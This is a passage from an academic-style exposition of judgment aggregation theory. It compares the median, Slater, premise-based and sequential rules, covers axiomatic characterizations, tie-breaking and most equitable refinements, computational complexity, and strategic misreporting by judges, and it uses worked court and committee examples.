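The seven-judge profile shows why the Slater rule violates reinforcement, the requirement that two groups with outcomes in common return exactly those outcomes when combined. One of the seven judges accepts everything. The other six are the three-judge example repeated twice, so they produce the usual three-way tie. Accepting everything is the only outcome the two groups share, so reinforcement requires it to be the only outcome for all seven. But the extra judge changes no majority decision, so the Slater rule still returns three outcomes, as does the maximal rule. For the remaining rules, Lang and colleagues rely on Young and Levenglick's 1978 theorem that, for rankings, only the median rule satisfies reinforcement, treats the alternatives alike, and follows the majority whenever its preferences form a ranking.

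The ranked agenda rule satisfies strong unanimity because it considers unanimously accepted propositions first, and these are consistent with one another because each individual accepts them all. Under the Young rule, a proposition that everybody accepts keeps its unanimous support however many people the rule removes. The Slater rule can overrule everybody even more easily than the median rule. In the earlier profile with three conditionals, where the median rule returned 28 outcomes, rejecting p reverses one majority decision and keeping it reverses three. The Slater rule's only outcome therefore rejects p, although all three individuals accept it.

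None of these six rules satisfies both reinforcement and weak unanimity on every agenda. A group that cannot defend overruling a unanimous judgment has reason to prefer the ranked agenda rule, while one that combines the results of several panels has reason to prefer the median rule. The Young rule does well in the table, but its outcome can change if every judgment set in a profile appears twice as often.

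### What singles out the median rule

In *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, Nehring and Pivato (2018) prove that the median rule is the only rule that satisfies reinforcement and two other axioms. They describe a profile by the share of the group that holds each judgment set, so their model is anonymous except that people can have different weights.

One of the other axioms builds on *supermajority efficiency*. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2019) bases this condition on the idea that larger majorities must take priority over smaller ones. To compare two rational judgment sets, one counts, for each threshold, how many majorities of at least that size each set agrees with. If one set agrees with at least as many as the other at every threshold, and with more at some threshold, the group must not adopt the other.

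With the seven judges, accepting everything agrees with two majorities of five. Accepting only p agrees with one majority of five and one of four, so it is inefficient, and the Slater rule violates the condition by returning it. With the 21 judges, the condition excludes the third repair, which keeps one fewer narrow majority than the second and is otherwise equal, so the ranked agenda rule violates the condition too. But the condition does not rank the first two repairs against each other, because one keeps more majorities and the other keeps a much larger majority.

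The full axiom, *ensemble supermajority efficiency*, applies the same test to several cases at once. Suppose 21 people decide two cases. In the first, they uphold two majorities of 12 and override one of 14. In the second, they uphold one majority of 14 and override two of 13. Each choice is efficient by itself. But if they reversed both choices, they would uphold one majority of 14 and two of 13, instead of one of 14 and two of 12. The axiom therefore requires a group to trade off majorities consistently from one case to the next.

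The remaining axiom is *continuity*. If the shares in a series of profiles get ever closer to those of a given profile, and a rule returns the same outcome for every profile in the series, it must also return that outcome for the given profile. A very small group can therefore change a very large group's outcome only by breaking a tie.

*For agendas that satisfy a mild richness condition, the median rule is the only rule that satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, reinforcement and continuity.*

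The richness condition requires that no linear equation relating the numbers of votes on different questions hold in every profile. The court's agenda meets this condition, but Endriss's does not, because the two statements of the verdict always receive the same number of votes.

Nehring and Pivato first show that efficiency and continuity leave only *additive majority rules*. Let the margin of a proposition be its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. An additive majority rule chooses the rational judgment sets J that maximize

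sum of g(margin of s) over all propositions s in J,

where g is an increasing function. If g(x) = x, this is the median rule. With the 21 judges, a function that counts an 11-to-10 majority as more than half as valuable as a 20-to-1 majority would select the Slater outcome instead. Reinforcement then forces g to be linear.

Each axiom is necessary. Without reinforcement, g can be non-linear. Without efficiency, the group could use *reversal scoring*, under which each person gives a proposition they accept as many points as the number of judgments they would have to change to reject it. Suppose five judges consider p, q and "p and q", and three accept only p while two accept only q. A judge who accepts only p gives p one point, because they could reject it without changing anything else, but gives "not q" and "not (p and q)" two points each. The majority outcome, accepting only p, scores 19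 points in total. Rejecting all three propositions scores 20, so the rule selects that outcome although no judge holds that view. On rankings, reversal scoring is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, but Lang and colleagues found that it violates monotonicity and weak unanimity on other agendas.

Without continuity, the group could break the median rule's ties by a fixed ranking of judgment sets. Continuity rules this out. If the three-judge example is repeated many times and one judge who accepts only p is added, the median rule's only outcome is to accept only p. The extra judge's share shrinks as the number of repetitions grows, so continuity requires the rule to return this outcome for the three-judge example as well. The same argument applies to the other two judgment sets, so on the court's agenda a rule must be irresolute to satisfy all three axioms.

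Nehring and Pivato consider reinforcement more convincing when a group seeks a compromise than when it makes findings of fact. If a judgment set imposes the smallest total burden of compromise on each of two groups, it also does so on the two combined. But if the judgments are evidence, one group may be unanimous on a question that splits the other evenly, and the combined evidence then differs in kind from the evidence of either group. For that case they offer another axiom, which requires the rule to respond to a change of opinion in one part of the group in the same way whatever the rest think. Together with continuity, this axiom implies reinforcement. A court's task is closer to fact-finding than to compromise, so the characterization gives a court a weaker reason to choose the median rule than it gives a coalition negotiating a common programme.

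### Deciding the premises first

Nehring and Pivato also doubt that premises and conclusions deserve equal weight. The median rule can weight them differently by counting some disagreements more than once. In the three-judge example, if disagreements on p and q count double, the court accepts p, q, and "p and q". If disagreements on "p and q" count double instead, there is a tie between accepting only p and accepting only q, and the defendant is not liable in either case.

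The *premise-based rule* takes the first approach to its extreme. It divides the agenda into premises and conclusions, takes a majority vote on each premise, and accepts the conclusions that follow. Endriss gives conditions that guarantee a single rational outcome:

- The premises are the agenda's simple propositions, such as p and q, and their negations.
- Every simple proposition that occurs in a conclusion is itself on the agenda.
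- The number of individuals is odd.

Any combination of answers to the simple propositions is consistent. The second condition ensures that these answers determine every conclusion, and the third rules out tied votes. The rule is therefore anonymous and resolute. A group with an even number of members needs a default answer for tied premises.

The rule does not count the votes on the conclusions. If one judge accepts everything, two accept only p, and two accept only q, it accepts p and q by three votes to two and finds the defendant liable, although four of the five judges disagree. This outcome disagrees with the judges' individual judgments eight times in total, more than any other rational judgment set would. The rule can even accept a conclusion that everyone rejects, as it would by committing the three employees to the sacrifice that they all opposed.

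The opposite procedure, a majority vote on the conclusion alone, is also anonymous, but it leaves the premises undecided, so the court would have a verdict without reasons.

### Deciding in a fixed order

Under List's *sequential rule*, the group considers the propositions in an order fixed in advance, whereas in the ranked agenda rule the order depends on the votes. If earlier decisions settle a proposition, the group accepts what follows from them. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote. With an odd number of voters, the rule is anonymous and resolute, and its outcome is always rational.

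In the three-judge example, the result depends on which question comes last:

| Last question | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | accept everything | liable |
| q | accept only p | not liable |
| p | accept only q | not liable |

Across all possible orders, a group with an odd number of members reaches exactly the outcomes of the maximal rule. The majority decisions it follows form a consistent part of M, and it overrides a majority only when that majority's decision would contradict this part. Conversely, the group can reach any outcome of the maximal rule by deciding the propositions in the corresponding part of M first. With the 21 judges, an order that begins with the six grounds leads the court to dismiss a claim that every judge upholds.

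In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List distinguishes two kinds of dependence on order. The stronger kind occurs if and only if the group's initial judgments are inconsistent. The weaker kind occurs if they are consistent but not deductively closed. In the earlier court of 30 judges with a quota of 21, for example, p and q each reached the quota but their conjunction did not. If the judges considered the conjunction last, they would accept it because it follows from their earlier decisions, but if they considered it first, they would leave it undecided.

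Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, treats both rules as cases of a single scheme in which some propositions have priority over others. The premise-based rule has two levels of priority, and the sequential rule gives each proposition its own level. Dietrich replaces independence with the requirement that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on people's judgments on the propositions relevant to it. Under the premise-based rule, for instance, p and q are relevant to the verdict.

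### What happens to neutrality

Endriss notes that the premise-based rule violates neutrality as well as independence, but so do rules that give no proposition priority. Suppose the seven judges also vote on an unrelated proposition c, and the same four judges accept both c and "not (p and q)". The median rule accepts c, which has a majority and contradicts nothing, but rejects "not (p and q)". Everaere and colleagues use this example to argue that ordinary neutrality is the wrong requirement, because it ignores how each proposition is connected to the rest. They replace it with a condition about permuting the agenda, similar to renaming neutrality. The median rule satisfies this condition, while the premise-based and sequential rules violate it.

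The premise-based rule fails renaming neutrality on the government's agenda of a, b and "a if and only if b". Any two of these propositions can be swapped, because a rational judgment set accepts either exactly one of them or all three. In the earlier example, one minister accepts all three, a second only b, and a third only the biconditional. Swapping b and the biconditional turns the second minister's judgment set into the third's and vice versa, so the counts stay the same. The premise-based rule still accepts b and rejects the biconditional, because it treats b as a premise. The sequential rule does the same if the biconditional comes last.

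On the court's agenda, the premise-based rule satisfies renaming neutrality because it treats p and q alike. The sequential rule satisfies it only if "p and q" comes last, and then the two rules coincide. If q comes last, the court in the three-judge example accepts only p, although exchanging p and q would leave the counts unchanged.

Both rules therefore avoid ties by using information that the votes do not contain. Sometimes this information has a good source. For example, legal doctrine makes liability depend on the contract and the breach, which is a reason to decide those first. A town council with several connected proposals may have no reason to decide any of them first, and then whoever draws up the list can choose among the outcomes of the maximal rule.

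### The cost of finding an outcome

The premise-based rule is easy to apply even to a large agenda. One counts the votes on each premise and then checks whether each conclusion is true given the results. This takes time polynomial in the size of the agenda and the profile.

The median rule is much harder to compute, because an agenda with 50 questions can have more than a quadrillion rational judgment sets. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* determines exactly how hard it is, starting with the simpler problem of whether some rational judgment set contains certain propositions and has at most K disagreements with the profile. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. If a machine could solve such problems instantly, one could find the smallest total number of disagreements by repeatedly halving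 the range of possible totals. With 100 people and 20 questions on the agenda, there are at most 2,000 disagreements, so 11 queries to the machine would be enough. One more query would determine whether any outcome with that smallest total contains the given propositions.

The paper proves that the median rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that can be solved in this way. The rule is therefore at least as hard to compute as any problem in NP, so no method is fast on every agenda unless P equals NP. This result concerns the worst case as agendas grow. A court with four rational judgment sets can compare them by hand, and the paper also translates the simpler question into an integer program, which standard software can handle. Lang and colleagues point out that agenda separability also helps. If 20 questions divide into two unconnected groups of ten, the court can compare at most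 1,024 judgment sets for each group instead of up to 1,048,576 for all 20 questions together. The median, Slater, maximal, ranked agenda and minimal change rules all allow this.

When outcomes can tie, one can find an outcome by building up a set of propositions, asking at each step whether some outcome contains the whole set. Asking about each proposition separately is not enough. In the three-judge example, one might first ask whether some outcome contains p. The answer is yes, so one asks whether some outcome contains both p and q. The answer is again yes, and adding the conjunction "p and q" completes the first outcome. If an answer is no, one replaces the latest proposition with its negation and continues.

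This method finds one outcome with one question per pair of propositions, but listing all the outcomes can take far longer. If a court hears ten unrelated contract cases and the votes in each are those of the three-judge example, the median rule returns 3¹⁰, or 59,049, outcomes. The court can learn whether the tie affects a particular verdict by asking only whether some outcome accepts "p and q" and whether some outcome rejects it. In the three-judge example, both answers are yes, so the tie does affect the verdict.

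A program that stops at the first outcome it finds breaks the tie without reporting it. If it checks p and q first, it returns a verdict of liable, but if it starts with "not (p and q)", it returns a verdict of not liable.

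## Breaking ties: from several outcomes to one

In the three-judge example, the median rule returns three tied outcomes: accept everything, accept only p, and accept only q. The court has to choose one, and the defendant is liable only if the court accepts everything. The median rule satisfies anonymity and renaming neutrality, and it is *deterministic*, so the same profile always gives the same result. Most ways of breaking its ties violate one of these three properties.

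### Four methods for one tie

The court could rank all rational judgment sets in advance, as Lang and colleagues suggest, and adopt the tied outcome that ranks highest. If "accept only p" ranks first, the defendant is not liable. This method is deterministic and preserves anonymity, because the ranking does not depend on the judges. It violates renaming neutrality, because if p and q are swapped, the court still accepts only p when it should accept only q. The method also preserves reinforcement. If two panels separately choose the same outcome, that outcome ranks highest in both ties, so it also ranks highest among the outcomes common to both.

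The court could instead let its presiding judge choose. If judge 1 presides, the court accepts everything. This rule is deterministic and satisfies renaming neutrality, because exchanging p and q in everyone's judgments also exchanges them in hers, but it violates anonymity, as the earlier example of the most senior judge showed. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2016) notes the same two problems in elections, where a fixed ranking of the alternatives violates neutrality and an appointed tie-breaker violates anonymity.

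In an election, the tie-breaker's ballot ranks all the alternatives, so it always settles the tie, but a judge's judgment set may not. In the earlier five-judge profile, "accept only p" and "accept only q" tie, with two supporters each. If the presiding judge is the fifth, who accepts everything, she disagrees with each tied outcome on two questions, so the court would have to ask her which she prefers.

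A random draw could give each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Anonymity and renaming neutrality then hold for the probabilities. These stay the same when judges exchange judgment sets, and swapping p and q in the judgments swaps them in the outcomes without changing each outcome's probability. The rule is no longer deterministic, because the court could reach different verdicts in two cases with identical judgments.

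Finally, the court could accept everything because this is the only tied outcome that stays the same when p and q are swapped. This preserves all three properties, but the verdict goes against two of the three judges for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The method also cannot break the tie in the five-judge profile, where swapping p and q changes both tied outcomes.

| Method | Outcome | Anonymity | Renaming neutrality | Determinism |
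|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, "accept only p" first | accept only p | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 1 chooses | accept everything | no | yes | yes |
| Random draw | each with probability 1/3 | in probabilities | in probabilities | no |
| Outcome unchanged by exchanging p and q | accept everything | yes | yes | yes |

Some rules need a tie-breaker before they can return any outcome. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) proposes a voting rule that processes pairwise majorities from largest to smallest. It keeps each one unless that would create a cycle or give an alternative a second defeat, and the alternative left undefeated wins. In Condorcet's puzzle, all three majorities are the same size. If the rule processes "x beats y" and "y beats z" first, it skips "z beats x", and x wins. A different order would elect y or z. The rule treats all voters equally and all alternatives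 equally when the majorities differ in size, but when some are tied, the tie-breaker can favour particular voters or alternatives.

### When a median is not unique

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, discuss a simpler version of the problem, in which an even number of people estimate a single quantity and the two middle estimates differ. The group can apply a tie-breaking criterion, such as taking the lower estimate, which violates neutrality. It can also choose one of the two at random, which gives up determinism, or return every value between them.

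Suppose four judges would award damages of £1,000, £2,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Every award from £2,000 to £4,000 has the same total distance from their figures, £6,000, so these awards tie. The tie-breaking criterion selects £2,000, while the draw selects either £2,000 or £4,000. If neither is used, the whole range remains.

With money, the court could also award the midpoint, £3,000, which is as good a median as any other value in the range. This works less well for judgment sets. "Reject everything" lies halfway between "accept only p" and "accept only q", because it differs from each on one question. In the five-judge profile, however, it differs from the judges' views more times in total than either tied outcome does.

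### The casting vote

A group can try to prevent ties by giving one member an extra vote. Suppose four people vote on a proposition and one of them, the chair, has two votes. Accepting the proposition then takes three of the five votes.

- If three or four people accept the proposition, they have at least three votes, with or without the chair.
- If nobody or only one person accepts it, it has at most two votes.
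- If two people accept it, they have three votes if the chair is one of them and two votes otherwise.

The extra vote therefore matters only when the group splits two against two, and then the chair's side wins. This makes it equivalent to a casting vote, and the same reasoning applies to any even-sized group.

A casting vote breaks ties on each proposition and preserves independence, but it violates anonymity. If the group splits evenly and the chair swaps judgments with someone on the other side, the result flips. *Breaking ties in collective decision-making* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2020) cites a 2013 theorem by Quesada for votes between two alternatives. The only rules that satisfy the theorem's seven axioms, which include weak forms of anonymity and neutrality, are majority rule and majority rule with one individual who can break ties.

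For whole judgment sets, the extra vote does not remove all ties, and it differs from a casting vote. In the earlier four-judge profile, the median rule with equal weights returns three tied outcomes: accept only p, accept only q, and reject everything. If judge 1, who accepts everything, gets double weight, three outcomes are still tied, but "accept everything" replaces "reject everything". A casting vote would have let judge 1 choose only among the original three outcomes.

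### Equal treatment within subgroups

A group with a chair can still treat its other members alike. In their 2020 paper, Bubboloni and Gori divide a committee into subgroups and require the result to stay the same only when members of the same subgroup exchange preferences. Suppose the subgroups have n₁, …, nᵣ members, and the committee ranks m alternatives with a rule that treats all alternatives alike and treats members of the same subgroup alike. The rule has a resolute refinement with both properties if and only if

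gcd(n₁, …, nᵣ, m!) = 1.

A board of 12 that ranks three options fails this test if it treats all members alike, because gcd(12, 6) = 6. If the board has seven executives and five outside directors, and may treat the two groups differently, it passes because 7 and 5 have no common factor greater than 1. A division into nine and three fails because 3 divides 9, 3 and 6.

If subgroups of equal size must also have equal influence, the formula multiplies each size by the number of subgroups of that size. For nine voters in three counties of three, this gives 3 × 3 = 9. These voters can always rank two alternatives but cannot always rank three, because gcd(9, 6) = 3.

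Some committees elect a few of their own members, so renaming a candidate also renames a voter. Bubboloni and Gori show that such a committee can break ties while treating all candidates alike and all other members alike if the number of members and the number of candidates have no common factor greater than 1. A committee of ten with three candidates meets this condition.

A committee with a president always passes the test, because the president forms a subgroup of one. In Condorcet's puzzle, for example, rotating the alternatives leaves the number of people with each ranking unchanged, but it changes the president's ranking. If the rule can take account of who the president is, the profile has no symmetry that would prevent the rule from choosing a single outcome.

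This result does not carry over to the court, because the judgment set "accept everything" stays the same when p and q are swapped, whereas every ranking changes when the alternatives are swapped. Suppose the presiding judge in the five-judge profile is the one who accepts everything. Swapping p and q then changes neither her judgment set nor the number of other judges with each judgment set, but it swaps the two tied outcomes. So no deterministic tie-breaker can treat the other four judges alike and also treat p and q alike.

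### Most equitable refinements

Some ties cannot be broken symmetrically, so a group might look for a method that breaks all the others symmetrically. Xia calls a resolute refinement *most equitable* if it satisfies anonymity and neutrality in every profile where at least one resolute refinement does. Neutrality here means treating the alternatives alike, which corresponds to renaming neutrality.

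No tie-breaker works for a profile exactly when each tied outcome changes under some relabelling that leaves the profile's counts unchanged. In one of Xia's examples, ten voters rank five candidates, and the candidates ranked last by the fewest voters win. In one profile, everybody ranks e last, so a, b, c and d tie. The only relabelling that leaves the counts unchanged swaps a and b, so a tie-breaker can choose c or d. In another profile, only a and b tie, and swapping them also leaves the counts unchanged, so no tie-breaker works.

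Less informative ballots make this problem worse. Suppose each voter names two of four candidates without ranking them, and the group must choose a first and a second. If everybody names a and b, the ballots don't distinguish a from b, or c from d, so such ties can occur with any number of voters.

Xia shows that a choice that works in one profile never prevents a good choice in another. Anonymity and neutrality connect a profile only to others in its family, and in each family either every profile has a tie-breaker that works or none does. One can therefore choose an outcome for one representative profile in each family that can be solved and relabel it for the rest, as in the earlier test for any agenda. In the remaining families, any backup method will do. The resulting refinement does as well as possible in every profile, so it is also the most likely to satisfy both conditions, whatever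 the probabilities of the profiles.

For the court, a fixed order is enough, provided that it ranks "accept everything" and "reject everything" above the other two judgment sets. Choosing either of these never favours p or q. The order has to choose between "accept only p" and "accept only q" only when those two alone are tied, and no tie-breaker works then anyway, because they have equally many supporters. With five judges, this happens in only 30 of the 1,024 possible profiles. In each of them, one judge accepts everything, two accept only p, and two accept only q.

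### Finding a most equitable refinement

In general, there are too many families to store a choice for each. Xia's method finds the representative when it is needed:

1. Fix an order of the alternatives, and use it to rank all possible counts of votes.
2. Find a relabelling that turns the profile's counts into the highest-ranked counts it can reach. These represent the family.
3. Among the tied outcomes that pass the test, return the one that ranks highest after this relabelling.

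If voters rank all the alternatives, finding the relabelling takes only polynomial time. It must turn one of the most common rankings into the fixed order, so there are at most as many relabellings to try as voters. For other ballots, the basic method tries every permutation of the alternatives, and 13 alternatives have more than six billion permutations.

*Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) gives a faster method for ballots that rank or approve some of the candidates. If each voter approves two candidates, for example, one can draw the candidates as points and each ballot as a line between two of them. Suppose four voters approve a and b, a and d, b and c, and b and d, respectively. Exchanging a and d is the only relabelling of the candidates that leaves this graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule can elect b or c, but not a or d.

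For more general ballots, Xia builds a larger graph and applies László Babai's algorithm for finding a standard labelling of any graph. The method runs in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than trying every permutation. It also determines whether a symmetric decision was possible, which by itself is often as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure.

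Xia's main theorems concern votes over rankings and committees. An appendix to the earlier paper shows that most equitable refinements also exist, and that the method of trying every permutation also works, for any ballots and outcomes that change consistently when the alternatives are permuted. This covers the court, with p and q as the alternatives. On other agendas, a relabelling may also exchange p with "not p", which does not permute alternatives. Most equitable refinements still exist there, because the earlier proof of the test for any agenda also works when the choice is limited to tied outcomes.

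Xia does not prove that the fast algorithms extend to agendas. Trying every relabelling is possible in principle, but ten logically independent propositions have about 3.7 billion relabellings. Even with a faster method, finding the median rule's tied outcomes would still be hard on large agendas.

### What symmetry determines and what it leaves open

Feys separates the part of a tie-breaker that symmetry determines from the part that somebody has to choose. His rules rank all the tied items, such as teams or candidates, instead of picking one. He puts two items in the same block if some relabelling swaps them without changing the record of results. A *completion* then ranks the blocks within each tie and the items within each block. Feys proves that every tie-breaker that ranks all the items and keeps each block together corresponds to exactly one completion for each possible input.

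In the three-judge example, "accept everything" forms a block by itself, and "accept only p" and "accept only q" form another. There are two ways to rank the blocks and two ways to rank the outcomes in the larger block, so there are four completions. The only rankings that are not completions are the two that put "accept everything" between the other outcomes.

Feys describes both parts of a completion as arbitrary and in need of information from outside the record. This is right for choices within a block, since nothing in the profile distinguishes accepting only p from accepting only q, but it is too strong for the ranking of the blocks. For example, a football league has to justify separating teams by goal difference, but it needs no outside information to do so because goal difference is part of the record.

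The burden of proof is a good tie-breaking criterion for a court. If the plaintiff must prove the case, a tie should count against liability, so the two outcomes that clear the defendant should rank above "accept everything". The choice between those two does not affect the verdict, but it remains arbitrary and could matter in a later dispute about whether the contract existed.

A group can also look for more information. Feys's example is a 2010 tennis match at Wimbledon whose final set reached 70–68. The organisers later capped the final set at 12–12 and added a short playoff, whose winner the earlier score does not determine. The court could add a fourth judge, who would settle the verdict whatever she thought. If she accepts everything, accepts only p, or accepts only q, the median rule returns her judgment set alone. If she rejects everything, three outcomes tie, but all of them clear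 the defendant.

### Equal chances and equal treatment

A random draw can give "accept only p" and "accept only q" the same chance, but the court then adopts one of them, although nothing in the profile favors it over the other. Feys notes that a uniform draw restores symmetry only in the probabilities. A deterministic rule that satisfies anonymity and renaming neutrality treats the judges and the propositions alike in the outcome itself. A draw therefore meets a weaker requirement and does not overcome the impossibility.

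That requirement also doesn't fully determine the probabilities. In the three-judge example, symmetry requires only that "accept only p" and "accept only q" be equally likely. If the court draws one of the three outcomes with equal probability, the defendant is liable with probability one third. Feys proposes drawing uniformly among the four completions instead. "Accept everything" ranks first in two of them, so the probability of liability rises to one half. Both draws treat all the judges alike, and p and q alike, so the court would need another reason to prefer one.

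Drawing uniformly among outcomes has the same fault as counting them as votes. In the earlier profile where 27 of the 28 tied outcomes accept p, the draw would accept p with probability over 96 per cent.

A lottery is arbitrary, but over many ties it gives no team a lasting advantage, whereas alphabetical order predictably favours the same teams. Feys argues that when teams are perfectly symmetric, a lottery is no better justified than alphabetical order, because neither uses the match record. He is right that neither method gives a reason for the result of a single tie.

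This defence works best when several parties have equal claims to something that only one can have. A court has to decide whether the defendant broke a contract, not distribute a benefit between equal claimants, and a one-in-three chance of liability does not reflect the strength of the evidence. The court could give the losing party a better explanation if it relied on the burden of proof or added a fourth judge. A random draw is easier to defend for a town council that can afford only one of three road schemes, if the schemes form a Condorcet cycle and the votes give the council no reason to prefer any of them.

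## Misreporting judgments under resolute and irresolute rules

A judge who knows how the court combines judgments may get a better result by reporting a judgment set she does not hold. Under a resolute rule, a false report can replace one collective judgment set with another, and she benefits if she prefers the new one. Under an irresolute rule, it can replace one set of tied outcomes with another. Whether she benefits then depends both on which outcomes she prefers and on how she expects the court to break the tie.

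### When a false report pays

A judgment set does not show what its holder wants from the group, so the theory needs an assumption about preferences, usually that people want the group's judgments to be close to their own. An individual's preferences are *closeness-respecting* if she finds J at least as good as J′ whenever J agrees with her on every question on which J′ does. *Hamming preferences* are a special case, in which she wants as few disagreements as possible. A resolute rule is *strategy-proof* if, whatever the others report, nobody can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting.

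The premise-based rule, which takes majority votes on the premises and derives the conclusions, is not strategy-proof. In an example from Endriss, the premises are p, q and r:

| | p | q | r | p or q | p or r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
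| Court | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Judge 3 disagrees with the court on four questions. If she pretends to accept p, the court accepts p and both conclusions. She then disagrees with it on only three, so she gains if she has Hamming preferences. Endriss notes that finding such a false report is NP-complete in general, but this worst-case result gives little protection against misreporting on an agenda this small.

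### Independence and monotonicity

Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a resolute rule is strategy-proof for all closeness-respecting preferences if and only if it is independent and monotonic. The following proof assumes that the group gives exactly one answer to each question.

Suppose the rule is independent and monotonic, and that when an individual misreports her judgments, the group accepts a proposition s that she truly accepts. If her false report includes s, then s has the same supporters when she reports honestly, so by independence the group still accepts it. If her false report omits s, then s gains her support when she reports honestly, so by monotonicity the group still accepts it. The honest outcome therefore agrees with her on every proposition where the dishonest outcome does, so she cannot gain by misreporting.

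Now suppose the rule violates one of the two conditions. Then there are two profiles and a proposition s such that everyone who accepts s in the first profile also accepts it in the second, but the group accepts s only in the first. If we change the first profile into the second by switching one person's judgments at a time, then at some step one person's switch from a judgment set A to a judgment set B makes the group reject s.

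- If B contains s, someone who really holds B can get s accepted by reporting A.
- If B does not contain s, neither does A, and someone who really holds A can get s rejected by reporting B.

Either person gains if she cares about s more than about all the other questions together.

On the court's agenda, the unanimity rule is therefore the only resolute rule that is anonymous and strategy-proof in this sense, preserves unanimity, and always returns a rational outcome. If every judge has Hamming preferences and the number of judges is odd, the premise-based rule is also strategy-proof on this agenda. A false report can only move the vote on a premise away from the judge's own view. If she accepts everything or rejects everything, this adds disagreements between her and the outcome. If she accepts only p, the best she can do by lying is to change the outcome from "accept everything" to "accept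 only q", and she disagrees with each of these on two questions.

This protection depends on the judge's preferences and on the agenda. In the three-judge example, the premise-based rule finds the defendant liable. If judge 2 falsely denies that there was a contract, the court clears him. She agrees with that verdict, so she gains if she cares most about it. Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, add "p if and only if q" to the agenda. The same lie then reduces her disagreements with the court from three to two, so she gains even if she cares equally about every question.

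### Comparing sets of tied outcomes

Under an irresolute rule, a judge may have to compare a tie between her favourite and least favourite outcomes with a single outcome in between. Botan and Endriss consider three attitudes:

- An *optimist* compares the best outcome in each set.
- A *pessimist* compares the worst outcome in each set.
- A *cautious* individual, in the strictest version, prefers one set to another only if each of its outcomes is at least as good as every outcome in the other, and at least one comparison is strict.

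A cautious individual does not know how the group will break the tie, so she changes her report only if doing so cannot make her worse off. *Strategyproof Social Choice for Restricted Domains* (Botan, 2021) also discusses milder forms of caution, which can compare more pairs of sets because they treat the outcomes common to both sets separately.

Whether a rule counts as manipulable can depend on the choice of attitude. Suppose the court in the three-judge example must also decide whether there was a written contract. Judges 1 and 2 think there was, but judge 3 thinks there was no contract at all. The maximal rule, which keeps as much of the majority outcome as consistency allows, returns all three judges' judgment sets. Judge 1's set differs from judge 2's on two issues and from judge 3's on three.

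If judge 1 reports judge 2's judgment set instead, that set becomes the only outcome.

| Judge 1's attitude | Honest report | False report | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | best outcome has 0 disagreements | 2 | no |
| Pessimist | worst outcome has 3 disagreements | 2 | yes |
| Cautious | 0, 2 or 3 disagreements | 2 | no |

Under the median rule, none of them benefits from lying. When judge 1 is honest, the rule returns only the first two judgment sets, so even the worst outcome has just two disagreements.

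### Protection when the majority is consistent

Botan and Endriss call a rule *majority-strategyproof* if nobody can gain by a false report when the majority outcome is consistent either in the honest profile or in the profile after the lie. They prove that, with an odd number of individuals who have Hamming preferences, additive majority rules are majority-strategyproof for optimists, pessimists and cautious individuals. As they define it, this family includes the median rule and the Slater rule.

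Let M be the majority outcome when individual i is honest, M′ the majority outcome after she lies, and d the number of disagreements between two judgment sets.

1. Her lie can only turn a majority decision against her own view. On every question where M and M′ differ, she therefore agrees with M, so d(Jᵢ, M′) = d(Jᵢ, M) + d(M, M′).
2. Suppose M′ is consistent but M is not. One person can reverse only majorities of a single vote, which are the cheapest for an additive rule to overrule. M′ overrules only such majorities, so an honest outcome J\* that overruled more decisions would score worse than M′. Hence d(M, J\*) ≤ d(M, M′).
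3. The number of disagreements between Jᵢ and J\* is at most d(Jᵢ, M) + d(M, J\*), which by steps 1 and 2 is at most d(Jᵢ, M′). Every honest outcome is therefore at least as good for her as M′, the only outcome after the lie.

If M is consistent and M′ is not, then by the same reasoning every outcome after the lie is at least as bad for her as M. If both are consistent, the rule follows the majority in both profiles, and majority voting is strategy-proof.

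Every honest outcome is at least as good for the judge as every outcome after the lie, so the judge cannot gain from the lie under any resolute refinement of the median rule, however it breaks ties. This argument covers every case for a court of three, because any two of the six profiles with an inconsistent majority differ in at least two judges' reports. So no single judge with Hamming preferences can gain by misreporting under the median rule or any of its 729 resolute refinements.

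In larger groups, the theorem can be applied after the vote. If the reported majority outcome is consistent, no single person with these preferences has gained by lying. The theorem does not cover people who coordinate their lies or who care about some questions more than others. In the three-judge example, a pessimistic judge 2 who cares most about the verdict would report that she rejects everything. This changes the result from a three-way tie, in which the defendant might be liable, to the single outcome "accept only q", which clears him.

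Botan and Endriss prove that the maximal and ranked agenda rules are majority-strategyproof only for the strictest kind of caution. The minimal change rule is not majority-strategyproof under any of the attitudes, because someone can gain by misreporting even when the majority outcome under honest reporting is consistent.

### Lies that pay without any tie

The median rule can reward a false report even if it returns a single outcome for both the truthful and the false report, when the majority outcomes for both are inconsistent. In an example from Botan's thesis, three people answer six connected questions, and only five judgment sets are rational. Person 1 accepts only question 4, person 2 accepts questions 2 and 3, and person 3 accepts all six. Person 1 falsely reports accepting questions 1, 3 and 4.

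| Questions accepted | Disagreements with person 1's true view | Total disagreements, honest profile | Total disagreements, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | **7** | 7 |
| All six | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 8 | **6** |
| 1, 4, 6 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The lie reduces the outcome's disagreements with person 1's true judgments from three to two. She gains whatever her attitude to ties, and no tie-breaking method can prevent this because there is no tie. The Slater rule returns the same two outcomes.

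### The comparison with voting

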